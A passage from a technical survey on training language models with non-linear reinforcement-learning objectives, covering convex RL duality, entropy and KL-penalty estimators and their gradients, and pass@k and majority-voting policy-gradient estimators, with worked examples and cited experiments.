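Here λ assigns a penalty to each response, λ·p is the average penalty, and F* is the *Fenchel conjugate* of F. For the agreement probability, F*(λ) = (λ₁² + λ₂²)/4, and the maximising λ is 2p, which is the first variation. At p = (0.8, 0.2), λ·p − F*(λ) is 1.36 − 0.68 = 0.68, as before.

Minimising F is now a game between two algorithms. One chooses the costs λ to make the expression in braces large, and the other chooses the policy to make it small. When the costs are fixed, the second algorithm's task is a standard problem with reward −λ.

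Training on the final costs alone would not favor the even split, because in the example they are 1 for both answers and every policy does equally well. Zahavy and colleagues proved more generally that, for some convex objectives, no stationary reward (one that never changes) has the same optimal policies. Their proof uses entropy. Every stationary reward has an optimal policy with no randomness, but the policy with the highest entropy may have to be random.

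The two algorithms therefore play repeatedly, and the guarantee applies to the *average* of the policies they produce. An algorithm's average regret is how much worse it did per round than the best single choice in hindsight. If both algorithms have average regret of at most order 1/√K after K rounds, the average policy is within order 1/√K of the optimum.

The agreement example shows why averaging is necessary. Suppose that each round computes the rewards from the average of all policies so far and then trains to the end on them. This combination is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method of convex optimisation. Starting from (0.8, 0.2), the policies are:

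| Round | New policy | First answer's share in the average policy | Agreement under the average policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.680 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.520 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.520 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.505 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | 0.56 | 0.507 |
| 6 | (0, 1) | 0.47 | 0.502 |

From round 2 onward, each policy is as bad as possible, but their average approaches an even split. To deploy that average, a developer would have to store all the checkpoints and draw one at random for each response. Drawing one checkpoint for a whole set of responses would bring the agreement back to nearly 1.

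### Small steps and the last policy

Language-model training normally keeps the last policy, so its steps must be small enough for that policy to converge. One way to limit a step is to maximise the current reward minus 1/η times the new policy's KL divergence from the current one, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The solution multiplies each response's probability by exp(η f(y)), where f(y) here is the current reward for response y, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

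In the example, with η = 0.5, the first answer's probability goes from 0.80 to 0.69, 0.60 and then 0.55, and the remaining distance roughly halves at each step. With η = 3, it goes from 0.80 to 0.10, 0.93 and then 0.07, and never settles.

Flow Density Control turned this scheme into a general method for image and molecule generators that optimizes a non-linear objective through a series of ordinary fine-tuning tasks. Guevara and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for expected hypervolume with a KL penalty that keeps the model near its pretrained version. If the steps are small enough, every step improves the objective, and the policies themselves converge to the optimum at a geometric rate. The theorem assumes that each subproblem is solved exactly, but a neural network only approximates the solution.

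Experiments by Guevara and colleagues suggest that the method also works with approximate solutions. In one, they trained a peptide generator to balance five properties, including how well the peptide binds to a target protein. For the target GLAST, random sets of 100 designs had an average hypervolume of 11.67, up from 2.78 before training. The stronger of two versions of TR2D2, an existing method, reached 8.56. They used a single-objective version of TR2D2 to solve each subproblem, so the improvement over TR2D2 probably comes from the recomputed rewards rather than a better optimiser.

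With a permanent KL penalty, training on a fixed reward can also lead to the optimum of a smooth objective. Suppose the objective is to minimise agreement plus the KL divergence from the original policy (0.8, 0.2). The optimum is about (0.67, 0.33), where the rewards are −1.34 and −0.66. Training on exactly those rewards, with the same penalty, leads only to that optimum. Training on the initial rewards instead overshoots to (0.55, 0.45). Computing the right fixed reward therefore requires knowing the optimum in advance. *Fenchel Tilting* (2026) uses the dual problem to search for this reward and the optimal policy together.

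### Policy gradients for general utilities

A parallel line of work, called *reinforcement learning with general utilities*, applies the gradient identity directly. A utility here is any function of the occupancy measure. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) states the theorem for agents that act over many steps. The reward is the derivative of the utility at the current occupancy measure, and one can estimate both this reward and the gradient from the agent's latest trajectories.

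The guarantees depend on whether the utility is concave. Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, proved that, up to logarithmic factors, about 1/ε³ samples are enough to bring the gradient's length below ε, though a small gradient can also occur at a poor policy. For a concave utility, about 1/ε² samples bring the policy to within ε of the best possible value. This holds even though a concave function of the probabilities is generally not concave in the network's parameters. Mixing a little of the optimal policy into a worse one always increases the utility, so some change to the parameters will improve the policy as long as they can produce that mixture.

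This last condition is doubtful for language models. The proof assumes an overparametrised policy, roughly one that can freely adjust its probabilities in each situation, but in a language model, changing the probabilities for one prompt can also change them for others. A more cautious conclusion is that training on recomputed rewards improves the right objective but may not reach its maximum.

More recent work extends the theory but doesn't close this gap. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses gradient updates directly to the policy for concave utilities, because optimising over occupancy measures is impractical when there are many states. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) again proves its guarantees for a mixture of policies.

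The developer may also have specified the wrong utility. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that trains against the worst utility in a set of plausible ones. When the utility is well behaved, the algorithm approaches a point with zero gradient at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the number of iterations. One of the paper's experiments is on safety training for a language model, whereas earlier tests of such methods mostly used small tabular problems.

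### Kinks, stale rewards and estimation

Some objectives have no first variation at the policies that matter most. The absolute gap between two success rates has a kink where the rates are equal. The reward favours the weaker group equally strongly however small the gap is, so steps of a fixed size keep overshooting the point of equality. The lowest group mean has a similar kink wherever two groups tie for the lowest mean. For the average of log p(x), the reward for a correct response is 1/p(x), which grows without limit as the success rate approaches zero. Liu and colleagues exclude both kinks and unbounded rewards by assuming that the utility's gradient is bounded and changes gradually.

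The game formulation handles kinks better. The absolute gap is the maximum of λ times the signed gap over λ between −1 and 1. An algorithm can change λ gradually instead of letting it jump between −1 and 1, much as the reductions approach to fair classification gradually updates its multipliers.

An out-of-date reward causes problems even when the objective is smooth. Reweighting responses by the ratio of new to old probabilities, as GRPO does, corrects for sampling from the old policy, but not for f itself, which was computed from the old policy. In the example, a reward computed at (0.8, 0.2) still favours the second answer after the policy has passed the even split. A small delay can be harmless, and Barakat, Fatkhullin and He use the reward from the previous step because it is independent of the new trajectory.

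The developer also has to estimate the first variation, because it depends on a distribution that can be observed only through samples. In *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) call it a "pseudoreward". They note that counting visits to every situation is impractical in large problems, and instead fit a second model to the occupancy measure. Language models make part of this easier, since they give the exact probability of any response they generate. But the objective often concerns the final answer, and a model can reach the same answer through very many different responses, so the developer has to estimate the answer's probability from the rollout group.

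An objective defined on k samples has an unbiased estimate if the group has at least k responses. Other objectives need a plug-in estimate, which is usually biased. CVaR, for example, requires an estimate of the reward level that separates the worst outcomes from the rest.

### Scoring the true distribution or a finite sample

Convex reinforcement learning scores the distribution that a policy would produce over infinitely many runs, but a user sees only a few. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two objectives:

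```
infinite trials:   F( E[d_n] )
finite trials:     E[ F(d_n) ],   d_n = the frequencies observed in n runs
```

For average reward, the finite-trials and infinite-trials objectives are equal, because the average of a linear function is the function of the average. For a non-linear F they generally differ, and their best policies may differ too. Mutti and colleagues proved that optimising the infinite-trials objective when the finite-trials one matters loses at most on the order of LT√(S/n), where n is the number of runs, T is the number of steps in a run, S is the number of situations, and L is a bound on how fast F can change. The loss vanishes as n grows but can be large for a single run.

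In one experiment, an agent moves among three states for six steps and tries to spread its time evenly, as measured by the entropy of its visits. The best policy for infinitely many runs chooses at random in every state. Its visits are even on average, but some of its 1,000 simulated runs were uneven. The best policy for a single run considers where the agent has already been, and its visits were perfectly even in every run.

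The same distinction arises when a developer scores a rollout group by its observed frequencies. Suppose one third of responses should give answer A and the rest answer B, and the penalty is the squared distance between the observed and target shares. With n independent responses, the expected penalty is

```
2(p − 1/3)² + 2p(1 − p)/n,   p = the probability of answer A
```

The second term comes from sampling noise, and the model can reduce it by becoming more predictable. The best p is 0 for n = 1, about 0.28 for n = 4 and about 0.32 for n = 16. It reaches the intended 1/3 only in the limit of large n. A developer who wants the true distribution to match has to remove the noise term from the score, but one who cares about the n responses a user will see should keep it.

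The second developer's objective is an average score over n independent samples, so the formula for k-sample objectives gives its first variation with k = n. But the agent in the experiment coordinated with its own earlier steps, and independent samples can't depend on one another. For example, with two possible answers, two independent samples agree at least half the time under any policy, while a model that writes both answers in one response can make them differ every time.

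## Entropy and KL penalties

Estimating a first variation usually takes several responses to the same prompt, but two of the most common non-linear terms need only one. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over responses, and developers reward it so that a model keeps exploring. *KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. A penalty on it discourages text that earns a high reward but that the reference model would almost never produce. At a single prompt,

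```
H(π)         = −Σ_y π(y) log π(y)

KL(π, π_ref) =  Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )
```

Entropy and KL penalties are both within-prompt objectives. If one policy always gives answer A and another always gives answer B, both have zero entropy, but their equal mixture has entropy log 2, so entropy fails the mixing test. When the number of possible responses is finite, entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so the results for KL also apply to entropy.

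### Why one response is enough

The derivative of π log π is log π + 1, which gives the two first variations:

```
entropy:   f(y) = −log π(y) − 1

KL:        f(y) = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1
```

Each sum has one term per response, and that term contains only that response's probability. The first variation at y therefore doesn't depend on how the policy divides the rest of its probability. Since a language model can compute its own probability for any text, the first variation at a sampled response can be computed by scoring that response with the policy and the reference model. Under pass@2, by contrast, the reward for a wrong response depends on the success rate, which is a sum over every correct response.

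The constants −1 and +1 are the same for every response, so they act as a baseline and drop out:

```
∇KL = E_y[ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ∇log π(y) ]
```

One can maximise average reward minus β times KL by training on the reward r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), recomputed at every step. At the optimum, π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). This combined reward is then equal for all responses, so the average update is zero.

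KL is also the average of a policy-dependent reward, log(π/π_ref). Treating this reward as a constant when differentiating still gives the correct gradient, because the omitted term is the average of ∇ log π under π, which is zero. For pass@2, treating the reward as a constant loses part of the gradient.

With π = (0.8, 0.2), the entropy rewards −log π are 0.22 and 1.61. Their average under π is the entropy, 0.50. Subtracting this average from the rewards gives advantages of −0.28 and +1.11, close to the −0.24 and +0.96 from minimising agreement.

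The first variation of the agreement probability, 2π(y), also depends only on the response's own probability. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends, for stability, a penalty equal to half the summed squared difference between π and π_ref. Its first variation, π(y) − π_ref(y), likewise uses only the response's own probability under each model, and always lies between −1 and 1. But a response of a thousand tokens may have a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. Both first variations are then practically zero unless one applies them token by token, while the logarithm of the probability is still an ordinary number.

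### Other divergences

KL belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences, which Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, defines as averages of a convex function of a probability ratio. Let ρ(y) = π_ref(y)/π(y), and call the convex function h, since f already denotes the first variation. Then

```
D(π) = Σ_y π(y) h(ρ(y))

f(y) = h(ρ) − ρ h′(ρ)
```

The first variation again depends only on the sampled response's probabilities under the two models. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lists h for the common divergences. The table gives the resulting penalties, shifted so that a response with ρ = 1 has a penalty of zero and negative values are bonuses.

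| Divergence | h(ρ) | Penalty | Policy gives y a tenth as often as the reference | Policy gives y ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(π, π_ref) | −log ρ | −log ρ | −2.30 | 2.30 |
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref, π) | ρ log ρ | 1 − ρ | −9 | 0.90 |
| Pearson χ² | (ρ − 1)² | 1 − ρ² | −99 | 0.99 |
| Hellinger | (√ρ − 1)² | 1 − √ρ | −2.16 | 0.68 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ρ log ρ − (ρ + 1) log((ρ + 1)/2) | −log((1 + ρ)/2) | −1.70 | 0.60 |
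| Total variation | ½\|ρ − 1\| | ½ if ρ < 1, −½ if ρ > 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The usual KL penalty is reverse KL, the only penalty in the table that keeps growing as the policy overproduces a response. Forward KL and χ² give very large bonuses to responses that the policy has almost stopped producing. The policy rarely samples those responses, so the gradient estimate is noisy.

The choice of divergence hardly matters when the model is close to the reference model. Schulman notes that every f-divergence defined by a smooth function h then matches KL up to a constant factor and third-order terms.

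### Estimating the value of KL

Developers also want to know how large the KL divergence is. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* advises watching it during training, because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Schulman compares three estimates from a response sampled from the policy:

```
k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ
```

The first, k1, is unbiased because KL is defined as its average under the policy. But k1 has high variance, and it is negative whenever the policy makes a response less likely than the reference model does, although KL itself is never negative. The second, k2, is never negative and usually varies less, but it is somewhat biased. The third, k3, adds ρ − 1 to k1. It is unbiased because ρ averages to 1 under the policy, and it can't be negative because log ρ is never greater than ρ − 1.

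For π = (0.8, 0.2) and π_ref = (0.5, 0.5), the true KL divergence is 0.193.

| Estimator | First answer | Second answer | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions whose means differed by 0.1. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. The bias of k2 was 0.2%. When the means differed by 1, the bias of k2 rose to 25%, and k3 had the lowest standard deviation. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better.

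Liu and colleagues dispute this as a general claim. If the reference distribution has much heavier tails than the policy, k3 can have infinite variance. It is also biased if the reference gives probability to outcomes the policy can't produce, because ρ then doesn't average to 1.

### In the reward or in the loss

A good estimate of KL doesn't necessarily have a good gradient. The average of an estimate k depends on θ both through the sampled responses and through the formula for k:

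```
∇E[k] = E[ k ∇log π ] + E[ ∇k ]
```

A developer who subtracts k from the reward treats it as a constant and gets the first term. One who adds k to the loss and lets the software differentiate it gets the second, because automatic differentiation doesn't pass through the sampling step. Either way, the result is a number multiplied by the score:

| Estimator | Multiplier when in the reward | Multiplier when in the loss |
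|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log ρ: correct | 1: zero gradient on average |
| k2 | ½(log ρ)²: biased | −log ρ: correct |
| k3 | ρ − 1 − log ρ: biased | 1 − ρ: gradient of forward KL |

Using k1 in the loss does nothing to keep the policy close to the reference model. k1 equals log π − log π_ref, and π_ref doesn't depend on θ, so the gradient of k1 is ∇log π. This averages to zero when the responses come from the current policy, so the penalty only adds noise. If the responses come from an older policy, the average isn't zero, but it still doesn't depend on π_ref. Minimising log π on those responses pushes the model away from the policy that generated them.

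The k2 estimate is biased, but it has the correct gradient when used in the loss, because differentiating half the squared log-ratio gives the log-ratio times the score. Tang and Munos (2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*) and Liu and colleagues both prove this.

Using k2 or k3 as a penalty in the reward can move the policy away from the reference. In the two-answer example, the policy gives the second answer 20% of the time, while the reference gives it 50% of the time. The k3 penalty is 0.584 for the second answer and 0.095 for the first, so training makes the second answer even rarer. Its penalty then grows, and the policy moves still further from the reference.

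Using k3 in both places corrects the gradient, because the two multipliers add up to −log ρ. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, get the same effect from a single loss by multiplying the estimate by the ratio of π to a copy of itself that is treated as a constant. This ratio equals 1, so the value of the estimate doesn't change, but the ratio's gradient is the score, which supplies the missing term.

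Where the KL penalty is placed also matters because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When the penalty is in the reward and all responses in a group earn the same task reward, their total rewards differ only in the KL term. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels β, so even a tiny penalty produces a full-sized update. Putting the penalty in the loss avoids this, but its strength relative to the reward then varies from prompt to prompt.

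### How the placements behave in training

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a policy with 100 possible responses, where they could compute the exact gradient. With four samples per step and no reward, k1 in the loss let the KL divergence rise as the parameters drifted at random. The correct gradient brought it down, and k3 in the loss did so more slowly. When they added a reward, k3 in the loss converged to a different policy, the optimum under a forward KL penalty. (They call KL(π_ref, π) the reverse divergence, the opposite of the naming used here.)

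The optimal policies under reverse and forward KL can differ greatly. Suppose there are two answers with rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy gives the worse answer about 0.005% of the time under reverse KL and 4.8% of the time under forward KL.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. The correct gradient and k3 in the loss produced similar curves of reward against KL divergence, probably because the policy stayed near the reference. They also tried distillation, training the 8B model to imitate a 70B one by minimising KL alone. The correct gradient worked there, but k3 in the loss made little progress.

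Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset with leave-one-out advantages, five responses per prompt and β between 0.05 and 1.

| Configuration | Gradient of reverse KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Biased (zero on average) | Unstable for some values of β |
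| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

Liu and colleagues had found k1 in the loss harmless in 200-step runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where its curves were almost the same as those without any penalty. Zero-mean noise can be harmless or destabilizing, depending on how much of it a run tolerates. Shah and colleagues also found that using each batch for several updates made the unstable configurations worse. For k1 in the loss, the push away from the older policy may partly explain this.

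At β = 0.05, using k1 in the reward gave better final accuracy than using k3 in the loss. For Qwen, the average relative improvement was 6.21% on two mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the improvement was larger in mathematics (15.94%) than in the sciences (3.65%).

Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the unbiased gradient. In a further test with Qwen, using k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss, which also gives an unbiased gradient, also beat using k3 in the loss alone. But the comparisons match β rather than distance from the reference policy, and one penalty can constrain the policy more than another at the same β. Lower values of β gave higher accuracy, so some of the gap may come from a weaker effective penalty. Shah and colleagues measured forward KL and entropy during training and concluded that neither directly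 explained the difference.

In their experiments on a code-reasoning task, training without a KL penalty worked best. But in asynchronous training, where responses come from a policy several updates old, both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty.

### Why k3 in the loss can still train

The multiplier 1 − ρ has the same sign as the correct −log ρ, and the two are almost equal near ρ = 1. Using 1 − ρ lowers the probability of responses that the policy overproduces and raises that of responses it underproduces, so with no other reward the policy still moves toward the reference model. The resulting gradient is biased for reverse KL but is a usable gradient of forward KL.

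The resemblance holds only near the reference. For a heavily overproduced response, 1 − ρ never exceeds 1, while −log ρ keeps growing, so k3 penalizes large drift less strongly than k2. In Liu and colleagues' runs, k3 in the loss did allow a larger gap from the reference than k2. For a heavily underproduced response, 1 − ρ becomes a very large negative number.

Common implementations limit this error by computing k3 separately for each token. Suppose the reference model assigns each of 200 tokens a log-probability 0.05 higher than the policy does. For a single token, the multiplier 1 − ρ is −0.051. If k3 is computed over the whole response instead, ρ is e¹⁰ and the multiplier is about −22,000, compared with −10 for the correct gradient.

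*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tests k3 on whole responses when training diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at a time instead of writing from left to right. Differentiating k3 produced severe instability and gradient spikes, and differentiating k1 led to collapse. The paper favours k2, which contains no exponential.

### Tokens and whole responses

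The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so one can split a KL penalty into token-level terms. Its gradient doesn't split as neatly. Write ℓ_t for the log-ratio of token t, log π − log π_ref, and s_t for the token's score:

```
whole response:   E[ Σ_t ( ℓ_t + ℓ_(t+1) + … + ℓ_T ) s_t ]

token level:      E[ Σ_t ℓ_t s_t ]
```

The token-level version omits the effect of a token on later divergence. Suppose both models choose A or B as the first token with equal probability. Their continuations match after A but diverge strongly after B. The full gradient reduces the divergence after B and also makes B less likely. The token-level gradient only reduces the divergence after B, because both models assign the same probabilities to the first token.

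*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the token-level estimate a biased surrogate with low variance. Giving later tokens smaller weights is an intermediate option that changes the average gradient but reduces noise.

The evidence on which version trains better is mixed. In Tang and Munos's distillation experiment, the full gradient reduced KL faster than the best token-level version, and subtracting a leave-one-out baseline helped further. But *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) got its most stable training and best results from a token-level gradient computed exactly over the whole vocabulary. It found no measurable gain from an unbiased alternative of the type that *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives.

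Zhang and Ba argue for the token-level version in reasoning tasks because the responses are long and the rewards reliable. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench with their method, compared with 50.8% with GRPO. Their method also replaced the fixed reference model with a moving average of the policy, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the token-level version. The main comparison by Shah and colleagues doesn't isolate it either, because k1 in the reward covers the whole response, while k3 in the loss is both token-level and a forward divergence.

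### Entropy over answers

A developer may care less about varied wording than about varied answers. Let P(a) be the total probability of all responses that end in answer a. Entropy over answers has the same formula as before, with P in place of π, and its first variation is

```
f(y) = −log P(a) − 1,   a = the final answer in response y

P(a) = Σ π(y′) over all responses y′ that end in a
```

The sampled response's own probability is only one term of P(a), and nobody can list all the others.

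Ordinary entropy, which is measured over texts, is a poor substitute for a measure of answer diversity. Suppose a model can reach the answer 12 through 1,000 different texts and the answer 15 through only 10. Entropy over texts is highest when all 1,010 are equally likely, and the model then answers 12 in 99% of cases. An entropy bonus intended to preserve both answers would nearly eliminate 15.

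The developer therefore has to estimate P(a) from several responses to the prompt. The share of the group's other responses that give the same answer is an unbiased estimate of P(a), but the logarithm of that share is a biased estimate of log P(a), and it is negative infinity when no other response agrees. The entropy of the observed shares is also a biased estimate of the true entropy. With two equally likely answers, the true entropy is 0.69, but the estimate from a group of four responses averages only 0.54.

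No estimate of entropy based on the answer counts in a group of fixed size avoids this bias, because the expected value of any such estimate is a polynomial in the answer probabilities and entropy is not. The probability that two answers match is a polynomial, so pairs of responses give an unbiased estimate of it.

Using the model's own probabilities can reduce the noise. Given one chain of reasoning, the model can compute the probability of each short answer, which gives more information than a single sampled answer. But P(a) is the average of these probabilities over all chains of reasoning, so estimating it still requires several chains. A KL penalty between two models' answer distributions also requires an estimate of the reference model's P(a). For entropy over meanings, a program or another model must first decide which sampled texts mean the same thing.

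## Pass@k, best-of-k and majority voting

A developer who samples several responses to one question needs a rule for turning them into a result. If a program can check the answers, one correct response is enough, and pass@k is the chance of getting it. If responses earn graded rewards, such as the share of unit tests that a piece of code passes, the developer keeps the best one. The average reward of that best response is *max@k*, which equals pass@k when rewards are 0 or 1. If users have no way to check answers, the developer can return the most common one, which is majority voting. (Training for it still requires questions with known answers.)

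Each rule assigns a set-level reward s to k independent responses, and the objective is its average:

```
J_k(θ) = E[ s(y₁, …, y_k) ]

pass@k and max@k:   s = the largest of r(y₁), …, r(y_k)
majority voting:    s = the reward of the most common answer
```

### The gradient of a set-level reward

The probability of drawing a particular set is the product of the responses' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The derivation for single responses then gives

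```
∇J_k = E[ s(y₁, …, y_k) · ( ∇log π(y₁) + … + ∇log π(y_k) ) ]
```

One can therefore sample k responses, compute s once, and multiply it by the sum of the k scores. This estimate is unbiased but noisy. Ordinary training averages over k responses, so the variance of its estimate falls as 1/k. Here the k terms are summed, and Tang and colleagues, in their work on inference-time objectives, say the variance is on the order of k.

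With pass@8 and a success rate of 0.5, about 99.6% of sets contain a correct response, so s is nearly always 1, which makes the estimate a plain sum of eight random vectors. The true gradient is only 8 × 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.06 times the gradient of the success rate.

The noise comes from giving every response in a set the same multiplier, so a wrong response gets full credit whenever its set contains a correct one. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) call this "hitchhiking" in *RSPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the estimator above and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy fell as k rose from 2 to 4 to 8, even though a larger k should have improved pass@8.

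Hitchhiking adds noise but no bias. On average, a correct response gets a weight of k and a wrong one gets k times pass@(k − 1), where pass@(k − 1) is the chance that its companions include a correct response. Subtracting the wrong response's average weight from both as a baseline leaves k(1 − p)^(k−1) for a correct response and zero for a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues use these weights, which they derive from the probability that a given response is the best of k.

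### Crediting a response for what it adds

Tang and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting the set-level reward that the other k − 1 responses would have earned without response i:

```
A_i = s(all k responses) − s(all except y_i)
```

The subtracted term doesn't depend on y_i, so the estimate stays unbiased. For max@k, only the best response has a non-zero advantage, equal to its lead over the second best. With 0/1 rewards, a set therefore produces an update only if exactly one response is correct. For k = 8, this is most likely at a success rate of 1/8, where it happens in 39% of sets. It happens in only 3% of sets at a success rate of 0.5 and 7% at 0.01.

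Tang and colleagues saw this sparsity when they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model's pass@4 on the training problems was already about 90%, and ordinary training did as well on pass@4 as training for it directly. On HARP, a harder set, training for pass@4 was clearly better. The sparse updates also moved the model less per step. Pass@k training gained more for a given KL divergence from the starting model, but ordinary training could compensate by moving further in the same number of steps.

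For majority voting, the advantage is non-zero only when removing one response could change the winner. Suppose five responses give either the right answer or one particular wrong answer, and ties count as half a success:

| Right votes – wrong votes | Advantage of each right response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 – 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 – 2 | +½ | 0 |
| 2 – 3 | 0 | −½ |
| 1 – 4 | 0 | 0 |

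Unlike pass@k, this objective can penalise wrong responses, but it gives little help to a model that is rarely right. At a success rate of 0.1, raising the rate by 0.01 adds about 0.03 to pass@5 and only 0.003 to the accuracy of a five-way vote. (The right answer needs fewer votes if the wrong ones are scattered.)

*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) also describes how the gradient concentrates around the voting threshold. It suggests starting with a low threshold, such as 10% of the votes, and raising it toward 50% as the model improves. When Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for majority voting, it gained slightly on the MATH training problems but did slightly worse on the test problems than with ordinary training.

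### Centring trains for k − 1 responses

The advantages for pass@k are never negative, so it is tempting to subtract their mean, Ā, as GRPO does with ordinary rewards. Tang and colleagues proved that this changes the objective. The mean advantage is the set-level reward of all k responses minus the average set-level reward with one response left out. Multiplying each part by the sum of the scores gives, on average, the gradient of J_k and the gradient of J_(k−1). (The left-out response's score averages to zero.) Therefore

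```
E[ Σ_i (A_i − Ā) ∇log π(y_i) ]  =  ∇J_k − ( ∇J_k − ∇J_(k−1) )  =  ∇J_(k−1)
```

Centring the advantages for pass@8 trains the model for pass@7 instead, which is a small change. Centring the advantages for pass@2 trains it for average reward, which is not a set-level objective. Centring the advantages for average reward changes nothing, because they already sum to zero.

Tang and colleagues extend the idea by leaving out more responses at a time, which gives a range of objectives from max@k to average reward. They also propose replacing the maximum with a weighted average that favours high rewards, so that more responses have a non-zero advantage.

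The table compares the test accuracy, in per cent, of the centred and uncentred versions on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Both versions used Llama 3.1 70B with k = 8.

| Algorithm | Objective | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Average reward | 26.2 | 35.1 | 39.8 |
| Policy gradient | Pass@8 | 20.6 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| Policy gradient | Pass@8, centred | 19.3 | 39.5 | 51.9 |
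| PPO | Average reward | 24.9 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
| PPO | Pass@8 | 21.2 | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| PPO | Pass@8, centred | 22.6 | 45.1 | 56.3 |

Training for pass@8 lowered pass@1 by 2 to 7 points and raised pass@100 by 10 to 15 points. Centring helped under PPO but not under the plain policy gradient. Aiming at pass@7 instead of pass@8 is unlikely to explain a five-point gain, so if the gain is not due to chance, lower variance is a more likely reason.

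### Averaging over every subset

The method of Tang and colleagues ties k to the number of responses sampled. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, remove this link. They sample n responses, where n is at least k, and average over every possible set of k among them. If c of the n responses are correct, the resulting estimate of pass@k is

```
ρ(n, c, k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
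```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of sets that contain no correct response. Evaluators of code-writing models already used this formula to measure pass@k, and Walder and Karkhanis derived the matching gradient estimate. It multiplies each response's score by a weight and adds up the results:

```
correct response:   k/n
wrong response:     (k/n) · ρ(n − 1, c, k − 1)
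```

Suppose one response in a group of four is correct and k = 2. The correct response is in three of the six possible pairs, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. All three of those pairs succeed, so the correct response has a weight of 3/6 = 1/2. Each wrong response is also in three pairs, but only one of them succeeds, so its weight is 1/6.

A plug-in estimate substitutes the observed success rate, 1/4, into the formula for pass@2, giving 1 − (3/4)² = 0.4375. This is the correct value if the true success rate is 1/4, but the observed rate varies from group to group. Over many groups of four samples at that true rate, the plug-in estimate averages 0.391, while the subset estimate averages 0.4375.

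The same bias affects the weights. Zhang and colleagues describe a plug-in version of their weights, which replaces p in k(1 − p)^(k−1) with the observed success rate. In the example, this version gives the correct response a weight of 0.375. Because the response is correct, it raises the observed success rate and so lowers its own weight. Their unbiased version uses only the other n − 1 responses and gives a weight of 1/2.

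### Three sets of weights with the same average

The weight of 1/6 on each wrong response is a milder form of hitchhiking. Walder and Karkhanis remove it with a baseline that generalises the one from Tang and colleagues. For each response in a set of k, they subtract the best reward among the other k − 1 members from the best reward in the set. For 0/1 rewards, this gives exactly the unbiased weights in *RSPO*, which are zero for every wrong response.

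In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) object that these weights are still never negative, so their average is above zero and they are noisier than they need to be. Williams found a similar problem with rewards that are always positive.

Subtracting the average weight of the other responses would bias the estimate, as in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, because those weights depend on response i. Takashiro and colleagues therefore recompute them without response i, which they call a leave-two-out baseline. The result has a simple form:

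```
advantage of i  =  average best reward over sets of k that include i
                 − average best reward over sets of k that exclude i
```

These advantages sum to zero in every group, and the gradient estimate remains unbiased. The method, MaxPO, requires at least k + 1 responses, since otherwise no set of k responses excludes response i. The table compares the weights for n = 4 and k = 2, including the common factor k/n.

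| Weights | One correct: correct response | One correct: each wrong response | Two correct: each correct response | Two correct: each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
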